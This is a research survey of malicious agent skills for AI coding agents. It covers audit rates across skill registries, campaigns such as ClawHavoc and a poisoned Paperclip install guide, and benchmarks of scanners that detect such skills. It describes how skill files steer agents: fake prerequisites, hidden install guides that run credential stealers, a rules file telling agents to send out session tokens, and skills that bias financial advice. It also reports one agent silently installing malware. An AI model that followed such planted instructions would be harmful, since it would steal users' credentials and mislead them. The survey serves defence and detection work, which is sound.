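A language model then compared each skill with its project's description and code, and only 15 pairs remained suspicious. That is 0.52% of the pairs that two scanners had already flagged, although the abstract's wording ("only 0.52% remain suspicious") could be misread as the share of all skills that are malicious. Even if the same rate held for all 8,153 pairs, about 42 would be suspicious, in a collection of 238,180 skills.

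The result is strong evidence that most alarms about skills in ordinary GitHub projects are false, but the check is easy to pass. To save money, the researchers gave the model at most 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the project's description, plus 100 lines from each of up to three other files. An attacker could pass by building a plausible project around a malicious skill. Two people also reviewed 18 randomly chosen repositories and judged all of them benign, but a sample that small is compatible with a malicious share of up to about 15%. The analysis also excluded ClawHub, the registry where Snyk found its 76 malicious skills.

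### Audits published since June 2026

Most later studies have returned to ClawHub with larger snapshots. Zhao and colleagues analysed the 66,157 skills in their April snapshot with the translation method described earlier and found 2,473 candidates. After running skills and reviewing them by hand, they confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the snapshot. Two publishers had uploaded 552 of these (88%). The other 75 make up 0.11% of the snapshot.

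Koc, Rivera and colleagues published security labels for 67,453 ClawHub skills in *ClawHub Security Signals* in June 2026. In their dataset, 25,504 skills (37.8%) are labelled suspicious and 206 (0.3%) malicious. The researchers, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, state that they are studying disagreement between scanners, not estimating how common malicious skills are. A headline figure drawn from these data could be under 1% or over a third, depending on which label it counts.

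*SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that at least one of skills.sh's three audits flagged 378 of 954 skills (39.6%). Most of the flags came from Snyk's scanner, which warned that 81% of the skills it flagged read third-party content. Without that warning and the one for unverifiable outside dependencies, Snyk's scanner would have flagged only 61 skills (6.4%). This is close to the 7.7% that Holzbauer and colleagues recorded for the same scanner in March, perhaps because they counted failed audits rather than all warnings.

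*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tested 633 real skills by installing them in several agents and checking whether material from the skill reached an operation that an attacker could abuse. It did in 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%). This rate is unrelated to the 26.1% from *Agent Skills in the Wild*. It measures exposure and does not show whether any of the skills were malicious. Small edits turned 15 of the skills into working attacks.

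The broadest count of malicious skills is 620 out of 150,108 (0.41%), from an analysis of seven registries cited in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026).

### The rates side by side

The table separates what scanners flagged from what people confirmed. It uses the date of each study's data where the study gives one, and the publication date otherwise.

| Source | Date | What the rate counts | Number | Out of | Rate |
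|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | Flagged for any risky pattern | 8,126 | 31,132 skills | 26.1% |
| | | Flagged at high severity | 1,619 | 31,132 skills | 5.2% |
| | | Flagged for prompt injection | 209 | 31,132 skills | 0.7% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | Flagged as candidates | 4,287 | 98,380 skills | 4.4% |
| | | Confirmed malicious | 157 | 98,380 skills | 0.16% |
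| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | Flagged for any issue | 1,467 | 3,984 skills | 36.82% |
| | | Flagged for a critical issue | 534 | 3,984 skills | 13.4% |
| | | Flagged for prompt injection | about 104 | ClawHub skills | 2.6% |
| | | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 3,984 skills | 1.9% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | Flagged by ClawHub's scanners | – | ClawHub skills | 46.8% |
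| | | Flagged by skills.sh's scanners | – | skills.sh skills | 23% |
| | | Flagged by SkillsDirectory's scanner | – | SkillsDirectory skills | 6% |
| | | Still suspicious after a check of the repository | 15 | 2,887 flagged pairs | 0.52% |
| Zhao and colleagues | April 2026 | Confirmed malicious | 627 | 66,157 skills | 0.95% |
| Koc and colleagues | June 2026 | Rated suspicious | 25,504 | 67,453 skills | 37.8% |
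| | | Rated malicious | 206 | 67,453 skills | 0.3% |
| *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* | August 2026 | Malicious, in a study it cites | 620 | 150,108 skills | 0.41% |
| *SkillSecurer* | September 2026 | Flagged by any skills.sh audit | 378 | 954 skills | 39.6% |
| *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* | September 2026 | Runs that reached a vulnerable operation | 743 | 2,963 runs | 25.1% |

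Confirmed rates are all below 2%, while flagged rates range from 0.7% to 46.8%. Snyk found the highest confirmed rate, 1.9%, in the smallest collection, while attackers were uploading skills in bulk to a new registry.

A few publishers largely determine the confirmed rates of malicious skills. If the most active attackers are excluded, the rate is 0.07% in the January study of skills.rest and SkillsMP and 0.11% in the April study of ClawHub. The studies used different registries and methods, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. But it suggests that the confirmed rate on a given day depends mainly on whether somebody has recently uploaded hundreds of copies of a malicious skill.

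All these rates also weight each skill equally, regardless of how many people installed it. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, a backup skill that collected passwords and keys had 2,847 downloads, but it counts for as much in the 26.1% as an abandoned skill with an unpinned dependency.

### What the counts miss

Audits can only examine skills that still exist. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that 7,353 of the skills in their crawl (17.3%) were already missing from their repositories. They suspect that malicious skills were more common among these, since registries and users remove malware when they notice it. Skills may also have disappeared because developers renamed or tidied up their projects, and nobody can now tell how many of the missing skills were harmful.

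The April snapshot of ClawHub shows how much an audit's timing matters. When Zhao and colleagues checked the registry's records again on 15 July, they could identify only 23 of the snapshot's 627 malicious skills. An audit that began that day would have missed at least 604 of them. A low rate of malicious skills after a clean-up is good news for people who install skills afterwards, but it doesn't measure the risk to people who installed them earlier.

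Short test runs cause a different kind of undercount. Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed 413 of their 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. About 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If the same share held across all 4,130, it would add roughly 78 malicious skills and raise the rate from 0.16% to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of those reviewed contained "dormant triggers" that had not fired within 60 seconds.

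If every dormant trigger concealed an attack, the malicious share would be about 4%, or 25 times the published rate. This is unlikely, because the original screening searched for patterns that are common in legitimate code, and many programs contain functions that a one-minute test would not reach. The researchers don't report how many of the triggers would have done harm. They correctly call 157 a lower bound, but their data leave the upper bound very uncertain.

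The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns. If one in 500 of these were malicious, that would add 188 skills, more than the study confirmed in total. The Snyk team likewise looked for malicious skills only among those its scanner had flagged. Such screening is most likely to miss attacks written in plain, businesslike English, so the confirmed sets probably underrepresent prompt injections relative to ordinary malware. None of these counts include skills shared privately or inside companies.

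*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (November 2026) covers the whole ClawHub registry and includes a step to measure what its screening missed. It distinguishes skills that a detector flagged, cases that two reviewers confirmed, and cases that the researchers could exploit with a harmless test program. The reviewers confirmed that the detector was right about a weakness, which an honest author may have left by accident. The confirmed cases are therefore comparable to the vulnerable skills in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, not to the 157 or the 627 skills that researchers judged malicious.

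## Malicious skill campaigns since February 2026

The first large criminal campaign against users of agent skills began on the ClawHub registry in the last week of January 2026. According to The Hacker News, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. On 1 February the security firm Koi disclosed the campaign and named it ClawHavoc. Koi had checked all 2,857 skills on the registry. Its *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 341 as malicious, 335 of them from this campaign.

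The 335 skills relied on a fake prerequisite. On a Mac it installed Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month, and on Windows it installed a different trojan. The attackers picked subjects that would attract either people with something to steal or a large number of people. Cryptocurrency tools accounted for 111 of the skills and YouTube utilities for 57. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch anyone who mistyped it. Many of the skills were copies of each other with random endings added to their names, such as auto-updater-3rk1s and auto-updater-5buwl.

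Koi treats the other six skills separately, but three of them also used a fake prerequisite, whose Mac version came from the same server. Two more contained a working search tool for the prediction market Polymarket, with one added line that gave the attacker control of the computer when the user ran a search. The last, a weather skill, sent the attacker OpenClaw's settings file, which holds the user's keys for paid AI services.

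### One infection from listing to theft

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines one of these skills, Yahoo Finance. Its package contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. At this stage, the attackers deceive the user by listing the skill as an ordinary stock-price tool.

The SKILL.md file then claims that the skill needs a helper program. It tells Mac users to open a web page, copy a script and paste it into the Terminal. If they do this by hand, the attackers have deceived them again, and the agent has played no part.

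But the agent reads the same instructions. Trend Micro tested a variant that points to a website offering a fake OpenClaw tool. OpenClaw visited the site and read the installation steps. With Claude Opus 4.5, it recognised the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, it either installed the program silently or kept asking the user to install it. Attackers need to deceive only the agent to get a silent installation. If the agent asks first, they must also deceive the user, who may be less suspicious because the request comes from their own assistant.

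Security firms disagree about whether the campaign worked more through agents or through people. Trend Micro presents it as a shift towards manipulating agents. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, describes it as a trick on people, carried out through a document. The original skills contain instructions for someone to paste a command into the Terminal, which supports Antiy's account. Trend Micro's test shows that an agent could do this instead, but not how often agents did so on victims' computers.

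While the script downloads the stealer from the attackers' server, it prints an official-looking web address to reassure a user who is watching the screen.

Next, the stealer deceives the user, whoever ran the script, with a fake system dialog asking for the Mac's password. In Trend Micro's test, macOS's security check had already rejected the program, so the user also had to ignore a warning. A last prompt asked for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Some OpenClaw users would already have granted this permission.

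Without further deception, the stealer collects Apple Notes, passwords from the Apple keychain, data from 19 browsers, files from 150 cryptocurrency wallets, and documents from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. It then compresses and uploads them.

### Many counts of the same uploads

By 2 February, VirusTotal had analysed 3,016 OpenClaw skills, including 314 from a single ClawHub account, hightower6eu, all of them malicious. These overlap with Koi's 341, so the two counts should not be added together. Both firms published the same digital fingerprints for the Windows trojan and one of the Mac programs, and Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* lists hightower6eu as the publisher of several skills on Koi's list.

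Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub's AI Plugin Ecosystem* reports that the blockchain security firm SlowMist later counted 472 affected skills. SlowMist's example skill fetched its malware from the ClawHavoc server and sent stolen files to the same domain that Trend Micro and Antiy identified. Many uploads would be counted two or three times if the figures from Koi, VirusTotal and SlowMist were added together to give 1,127 skills.

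Other counts cover the same few days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives an early, smaller figure. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* separates a first group of uploads from a much larger second one. Antiy searched ClawHub's upload history, including packages the registry had already removed.

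| Source | What it counts | Date of uploads or count | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT | Harmful skills on ClawHub and GitHub | 27 January to 1 February | Over 230 |
| OpenSourceMalware | Malicious skills, first group | 27 to 29 January | 28 |
| OpenSourceMalware | Malicious skills, second group | 31 January to 2 February | 386 |
| Koi | Malicious skills among 2,857 | 1 February | 341 |
| VirusTotal | Malicious skills from one account | 2 February | 314 |
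| Antiy | Malicious packages in the upload history | 5 February | 1,184 |
| Koi | Malicious skills found as ClawHub passed 10,700 | 16 February | 824 |
| Crowdfund Insider | Skills that SlowMist considered affected | 2026 | 472 |

Koi's 824 skills, about 7.7% of ClawHub at the time, may be the source of Cisco's March figure of over 800.

These counts don't show how many attackers there were. Antiy traced its 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, two of which uploaded 90% of them (677 from hightower6eu and 390 from sakaen736jih). One person can hold several accounts, so there may have been far fewer than 12 attackers. Antiy's list could also be incomplete, because Bitdefender found one of the skills on Koi's list under the account devbd1, which Antiy does not mention. The shared server is better evidence of a common culprit than Atomic Stealer, which is poor evidence on its own because anyone can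 rent it.

Upload counts are an even poorer measure of the number of victims. A criminal can publish thirty copies of an auto-updater to appear in more searches, but a user needs only one of them. Antiy found that 60 malicious packages from one account, still available on 5 February, had been downloaded 14,285 times in total, an average of about 238 each. Some of these downloads may have come from security firms collecting samples, and a person who downloaded a skill was not infected unless they or their agent also installed the fake prerequisite.

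ClawHub's maintainers had manually removed the skills they knew about by 3 February, two days after Koi's disclosure. They also added a button for reporting skills. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that they then began scanning every skill with VirusTotal. But copies remained on SkillsMP and skills.sh, where Trend Micro found them. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes a GitHub repository for ClawHub skills that also kept serving them despite several complaints to the OpenClaw team.

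### The infostealers reported in June

Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, reviewed ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Two, published on 17 May, were presented as help with the trading site TradingView but delivered a Mac infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other private data. They used the ClawHavoc method almost unchanged, with a fake prerequisite and a web page of commands to paste. The server and the stealer were new, so the attackers could have been the ClawHavoc group or somebody copying it.

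A third skill, omnicogg, delivered Atomic Stealer from the original ClawHavoc server, which was still active more than three months after Koi had exposed it. The security firm JFrog had disclosed omnicogg in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

Unit 42 chose these five skills to illustrate different methods and gives no rate, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the registry's tens of thousands of skills were malicious. They do show that ClawHub's new scanning had not ended the fake prerequisite attack.

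### Skills that turned malicious after publication

In July, an attacker published clean skills and added malware later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the operation from the history of the attacker's GitHub repository. The attacker targeted users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose developers publish their own skills.

On 2 July, an account called karli-paperclip registered a web address and a GitHub organisation with names close to Paperclip's, and copied the whole project. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless. On 11 July, the attacker added a poisoned installation guide in seven places. The malicious skills were eighth on the registry's trending list that day.

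The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. They directed the agent to the installation guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so a reader who stopped at SKILL.md would have missed the attack. The guide presented its method as the only supported way to install the software. One command in the guide downloaded a program, ran it and deleted it. On a Mac or Linux computer, the program checked 127 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent what it found to the attacker.

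Here the attacker mainly deceives the agent. The user may have asked only for help with Paperclip and never seen the guide, but a person following it by hand would have run the same program.

The attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI. Security researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one, but both packages recorded downloads until 26 July. The poisoned skills, by contrast, remained on skills.sh for three weeks, until Zenity noticed them late on 1 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

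### What 1.7 million installs means

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the malicious Paperclip skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* both explain that these are not unique users, although TechRadar's headline calls them downloads and uses the word "victims". Zenity says it does not know how many people were affected.

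The total of 1.7 million is the sum of six separate skills' install counters, which were nearly equal. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and all six together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, several of the skills showed close to 300,000 each. The simplest explanation is that most installations added all six skills at once. If all of them did, the total would represent about 283,000 installations.

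The install count may be higher than the number of people who installed the skills, because one developer can install them on several machines and an automated system may reinstall them every time it starts. The attacker could also have inflated the counters to get onto the trending list. A copy of somebody else's project, published by an account with no earlier public activity, had 2,264 installs for a single skill three days after its creation, which is a lot for an unknown publisher.

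An installation did not necessarily lead to a theft. The installation total includes people who installed clean versions of the skills before 11 July. Later users were at risk mainly if their agent opened and followed the installation guide, or if they ran the attacker's copy of Paperclip. When Zenity ran the skills in a test environment, the program collected credentials. The number of victims could be anywhere from a handful to many thousands.

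### Campaigns reported in the autumn

In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) followed up the company's analysis of 35,878 skills. That is the number submitted to VirusTotal, not the number it found to be malicious.

Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports a count by the security company Acronis, published in November. The skills posed as utilities and delivered trojans, infostealers and cryptocurrency miners, which use the victim's computer to earn money for the attacker. The article does not date the uploads, so some or most of the 575 could be ClawHavoc skills rather than new attacks.

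A campaign called TrojanPony is better documented. The security firm AIR described it on 27 November. It was a real attack, unlike the harmless test skill AIR had planted earlier in the year (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). According to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, the attackers had been copying well-known Claude Code skills since July and adding words such as "improved" to their names. The copies largely did what users expected.

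On Windows, they also started a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater ran, Windows also loaded a malicious library that the attackers had placed next to it. The library configured Microsoft Defender to ignore certain files and installed a trojan called MopsStealer. The skill appeared to work, and it had no prerequisite that might have made the user suspicious.

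AIR counted 487 affected repositories on 26 November: 413 surviving forks of the malicious skills, 51 repositories linked to a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 that belonged to a legitimate developer, and three fraudulent AI applications. The attackers got into the developer's repositories with a stolen access token. Most of the 487 were never legitimate projects, although the headline of IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络* (2026) describes them as having fallen to the attack.

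Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and the researchers suspect the attackers inflated this number to look trustworthy. One malicious skill was still listed on skills.sh on 26 November, more than four months after the campaign began.

### Delivering malware and turning the agent

Most of these campaigns used skills to deliver conventional malware. ClawHavoc, for example, would work without a language model, because a person can read the setup instructions and paste the command. The damage comes from Atomic Stealer, which existed before agent skills. Sixteen antivirus engines recognised the malware when VirusTotal checked the program from the Yahoo Finance skill.

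Two of the five skills in Unit 42's report relied on the agent to do the harm. One, money-radar, offered financial advice to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions made the agent fetch a list of about 60 products before answering any financial question, and always use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the installed skill. The skill delivered no malware for antivirus software to detect, and its advice looked neutral to users.

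The other, letssendit, directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before the launch of a new token. The operator would buy the token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and could then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme and explains how the operator would profit, but gives no figure for the profit. Some users may have joined knowingly, hoping to make money.

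TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a malicious rules file, AGENTS.md, that Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious npm package and send out session tokens, which let an attacker use an account without its password. Forever Security stopped the attack and later reproduced it with Codex and Claude Code.

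This case combines prompt injection with ordinary malware. The text takes over the agent, which then installs the package. The case is also evidence of an attempted attack through a rules file outside a laboratory, though the evidence comes from one machine and one company. Forever Security could not establish how the file got onto the machine, but assumes a compromised website placed it there through the browser.

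These cases match the January audit of skills.rest and SkillsMP, where skills that downloaded external code far outnumbered those that told the agent to override its rules. Attackers may prefer conventional malware because they can rent it and it works whichever model the victim uses. But it is also easier to detect, because once investigators identify a malicious program or server, they can find every skill that uses it. This method doesn't detect skills that only give biased advice.

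### Losses and undetected attacks

The reports describe in detail what the malware could steal, but they give no total for confirmed victims or stolen money. Victims may not know that a skill caused their loss, since a thief can use a password weeks after stealing it. The attackers' servers would hold better evidence, but researchers usually see only the malware that contacts those servers.

Nearly all the firms behind these reports sell security products, which gives them a reason to publish the largest number available. Koi's report ends by promoting its own skill scanner, and Palo Alto Networks, whose researchers wrote the June report, now sells a Koi product. The firms' commercial interest is a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks happened, because they published file fingerprints, server addresses and skill names that others could check, and competing firms independently found the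 same server.

The known campaigns probably overrepresent careless attackers. The ClawHavoc publishers uploaded hundreds of near-identical skills that shared one server, so a researcher who found one could quickly find the rest. An attacker who published a single useful skill with its own server and targeted only a few companies would be much harder to notice.

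## How well scanners and reviewers detect malicious skills

After the ClawHavoc campaign, ClawHub began scanning every skill with VirusTotal. By 31 May 2026 it had added several more checks, which Koc and colleagues describe. When an author uploads a skill's files or links to a source repository, three scanners examine the skill. A static analyser searches the text and code for fixed patterns, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords. VirusTotal compares the files with the records of about 70 antivirus engines and looks up web addresses. SkillSpector, an open-source tool from NVIDIA, combines fixed rules with a language model to find risks in what the skill tells an agent to do.

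The registry's own system, ClawScan, then passes these results and information about the skill's origin and moderation history to a language model (GPT-5.5 in 99.6% of cases). The model labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawScan also produces a Skill Card, a short document about the skill. Cryptographic signing of approved skills was still a proposal in May.

A "suspicious" label advises users to review the skill before trusting it but doesn't remove the skill from the registry. The checks are meant to run before publication, but 1,580 public skills had no VirusTotal result.

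Three outside companies (Gen, Socket and Snyk) scan the skills on skills.sh, according to *The sorry state of skill distribution*, a report by the security firm Trail of Bits. Users can also run open-source scanners before installing a skill. Besides SkillSpector, the best known are Cisco's Skill Scanner and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard.

### Three methods and what they miss

Scanners that use fixed patterns give the same answer every time, and in tests reported in *SKILLLITE* they took less than a second per skill. Antivirus signatures work similarly, by recognising known malware. But a pattern match doesn't show whether an upload serves the user, and an attacker can describe the same action in many different words.

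A language model can compare a skill's actions with its stated purpose. It is slower, at about 7 to 97 seconds per skill in the same tests, and its verdict can depend on which model is used. It also raises many false alarms, because legitimate skills install software, run commands and request access tokens too. Because scanning a whole registry is expensive, operators have an incentive to use cheaper, weaker models.

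The third method is to run the skill in a sandbox and record its files, network connections and commands. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate signal, but expensive. None of ClawHub's three scanners fully observes what a skill does when it runs. At six minutes per skill, the limit in one of the benchmarks below, testing ClawHub's 67,453 skills once would take up to about 6,700 machine-hours. A test run can also miss an attack that waits for a particular request or a later session, and the activity log will look normal if the harm is biased advice.

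### How far ClawHub's scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners' results on those 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of them, VirusTotal 7.75% and the static analyser 6.57%. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three.

For each pair of scanners, the researchers calculated overlap by dividing the number of skills both flagged by the number either flagged. The highest overlap was 10.4%. This measure exaggerates disagreement when one scanner flags many more skills than the other. SkillSpector flags about six times as many skills as VirusTotal, so their overlap would have been only 15.9% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, compared with the actual 9.4%. The static analyser and VirusTotal flag similar numbers of skills, so their overlap of 6.5% is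 better evidence that scanners find different things.

Of the 206 skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. These figures do not measure recall, because ClawScan used the scanners' results to reach its verdicts, and the researchers did not release any human labels to check those verdicts against. The label also covers more than attacks on users. ClawHub applied it to a browser tool that advertised ways around websites' bot detection, although the tool may not harm the person who installs it.

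The researchers say SkillSpector's figure is low because it examines instructions, while the evidence of malware is mostly in bundled code. This can't be the whole explanation, because SkillSpector flagged 32.7% of the clean skills, and a scanner that couldn't detect the malware should have flagged the malicious skills at about the same rate. Some malicious skills may have had no SkillSpector result, which the study counts as not flagged.

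Many flags accurately describe skills that do nothing wrong. One clean skill received SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100 because it copies meeting notes to the user's computer using an existing login, as documented. ClawScan had better grounds for marking a remote control for Roku televisions as suspicious. A known OpenClaw maintainer had published the skill, but it could also take commands through Telegram, which its author had not properly disclosed.

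### MalSkillBench

To tell which scanner is right when they disagree, researchers need skills already known to be malicious or harmless. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones and used them to test ten scanners in 12 configurations.

Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks. The researchers started from public reports, searched ClawHub and its mirrors for related uploads, and recovered deleted files from repository histories. Two security researchers then checked each skill. Of the 703, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 569 (81%). Only 12 tried to change the agent's goals, identity or rules.

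A scanner could therefore do well on the real skills by recognising one campaign. To cover other attacks, Guo and colleagues had a language model write malicious skills based on known malware and prompt injections. They ran all 3,757 in a sandbox with a coding agent and kept 3,214. Another 27 skills came from the test suites of existing scanners.

The researchers call the generated skills "runtime-verified", but this doesn't always mean the attack worked, because they also kept prompt injections that the agent recognised and refused. That is reasonable for testing scanners, which should catch failed attacks too, but the share they kept is not an attack success rate.

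The table shows how many malicious skills each configuration caught and how many of the 4,000 harmless skills it flagged. A dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

| Scanner | Recall, all malicious skills (%) | Recall, 703 real skills (%) | False alarms out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4 | – | 937 |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7 | 98.2 | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6 | 74.0 | 620 |
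| SkillScan-Security | 84.0 | – | 2,542 |
| LLM Guard | 44.6 | – | 1,215 |
| Cisco, fixed rules | 35.6 | – | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7 | 77.2 | 82 |
| Sentry, fixed rules | 28.7 | – | 548 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6 | 87.9 | 4 |
| Panguard, fixed rules | 18.6 | – | 229 |
| SkillScan | 14.5 | – | 244 |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7 | – | 858 |

VirusTotal ranks near the bottom on the full benchmark but second among the four scanners with reported results on real skills. It caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly. Its high score on real skills therefore depends on attackers continuing to use malware that antivirus companies can recognise.

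VirusTotal's four false alarms also understate how often it flags harmless skills, because the ones tested were ClawHub's most downloaded and had all passed the registry's screening, which includes VirusTotal. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawScan labelled clean.

In the paper's detailed results, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the skills with prompt injections, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. Other scanners did much worse on prompt injections than on malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those with prompt injections, and Cisco's fixed rules caught 46.9% and 18.7%, respectively.

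Guo and colleagues also tried tools built for other purposes. Attention Tracker, a prompt injection detector, flagged every skill in the benchmark, including the harmless ones. GuardDog, a scanner for malicious code packages, flagged only 49 harmless skills but missed 84.6% of the malicious ones.

### Newer detectors on real skills

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) wanted to avoid having a large language model read every skill in full. They reasoned that an instruction can affect a model only if the model attends to it. Attention is the numerical weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes a new one.

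Their detector splits a skill into passages, such as paragraphs, list items and code blocks, and a very small model reads the whole text. In the version used on the registries, the score of a passage s is

score(s) = Σ Aᵢ, summed over every token i in s,

where Aᵢ is the average attention that token i receives. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then reads the five highest-scoring passages and decides whether any is malicious.

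In a laboratory test of 141 skills, 21 of them malicious, the larger model caught 11 when it read the five selected passages and 10 when it read every passage. It raised no false alarms either way. The one-skill difference is too small to show that selecting passages improves detection, though selection does reduce the amount of text to read.

The researchers then used the attention method to scan 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh, at an estimated cost of $34. Having the same model read every skill in full cost about $76. People later confirmed that 131 of the flagged skills were malicious. The attention method had flagged 109 of these and the full reading 81.

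On 78 of the reviewed skills, 65 of them malicious, the new detector caught 62, SkillSpector 13 and Cisco's scanner 10. This comparison favours the new detector, because it or the full reading had already flagged all 78 skills. Etteib and colleagues describe the other two as keyword scanners, so they probably ran Cisco's scanner without its language model. With a language model, Cisco's scanner caught 98.2% of the real skills in MalSkillBench.

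*From Instructions to Exploits*, published in October 2026, tests the detector that translates instructions into program-like statements. Zhao and colleagues added labels to the translation that record where each piece of data came from, how sensitive it is and what the skill can do with it. The detector then applies fixed rules to find dangerous combinations, such as disguised content that reaches a command. The researchers tested it and seven other detectors on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, using five language models for the tools that need one.

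The new detector had an average recall of 95.2% and a precision of 80.2%. AI-Infra-Guard came closest overall, with a recall of 84.3% and a precision of 82.0%. Most of its shortfall came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, with which it caught only 61.5% of the malicious skills. Averaged over the other four models, AI-Infra-Guard classified 86.4% of all skills correctly, and the new detector 85.9%. The new detector's clearest advantages are that it depends less on the choice of model and uses about a quarter as many tokens.

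The test set included the PowerPoint backup skill. The two tools that used only fixed rules classified it as harmless. Three that used language models either missed it or gave different verdicts depending on the model used. Only AI-Infra-Guard, SkillSpector and the new detector detected it.

*SKILLLITE*, from September 2026, uses a language model small enough to run on a company's own machines. Fixed rules collect suspicious behaviour from the whole skill, and the model works out what the skill is for and judges whether the behaviour fits. Without the step that works out the purpose, recall on one benchmark fell from 96.1% to 29.2%. A small model apparently misses most malicious skills unless it has a stated purpose to compare their behaviour with.

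Its recall was 86.9% on MalSkillBench. It was 96.1% on SkillTrustBench, another benchmark, but the researchers had removed 1,014 skills labelled "suspicious" from it, and those were probably the hardest to classify. On the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed in public registries, recall was 73.7%. It flagged about 5% of harmless skills in all three tests.

Another scanner, SkillWard, caught 60.7% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and 82.1% in SkillTrustBench, but only 7.1% of the 157 real ones. A high score on generated attacks can therefore be a poor guide to performance on a registry.

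### Why most alarms are false

Benchmarks usually contain about as many malicious skills as harmless ones. Registries do not, and this changes what an alarm means.

Suppose that 16 of 10,000 skills are malicious, which is close to the 157 confirmed in 98,380. A scanner with 90% recall catches about 14 of the 16. If it also flags 5% of the 9,984 harmless skills, it raises about 499 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

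precision = (recall × malicious share) / (recall × malicious share + false-alarm rate × harmless share),

which gives 2.8%, or about one alarm in 36. On a benchmark with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, the same scanner would have a precision of 94.7%.

Improving recall would barely help, because catching all 16 malicious skills would add only two true alarms. For half of its alarms to be correct, the scanner could flag at most about 0.14% of harmless skills.

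The table applies this calculation to the rates that *SKILLLITE* reports for the 157 real malicious skills and 299 harmless ones.

| Scanner | Recall (%) | Harmless skills flagged (%) | True alarms per 10,000 skills | False alarms per 10,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKILLLITE | 73.7 | 4.8 | 12 | 479 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87.3 | 16.7 | 14 | 1,667 |
| Skill-Vetter | 89.2 | 23.8 | 14 | 2,376 |
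| Cisco, with language model | 81.5 | 26.4 | 13 | 2,636 |
| SkillSpector, with language model | 20.9 | 20.7 | 3 | 2,067 |
| SkillSpector, fixed rules | 15.9 | 13.7 | 3 | 1,368 |
| Cisco, fixed rules | 7.2 | 4.4 | 1 | 439 |
| SkillWard | 7.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 30 |

When SkillSpector ran with GPT-4.1-nano, a weak language model, it flagged malicious and harmless skills almost equally often, so its alarms were practically no help in telling them apart. With GPT-5.4, it flagged 99.1% of malicious skills in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but the precision they report implies that it also flagged about 61% of the harmless ones.

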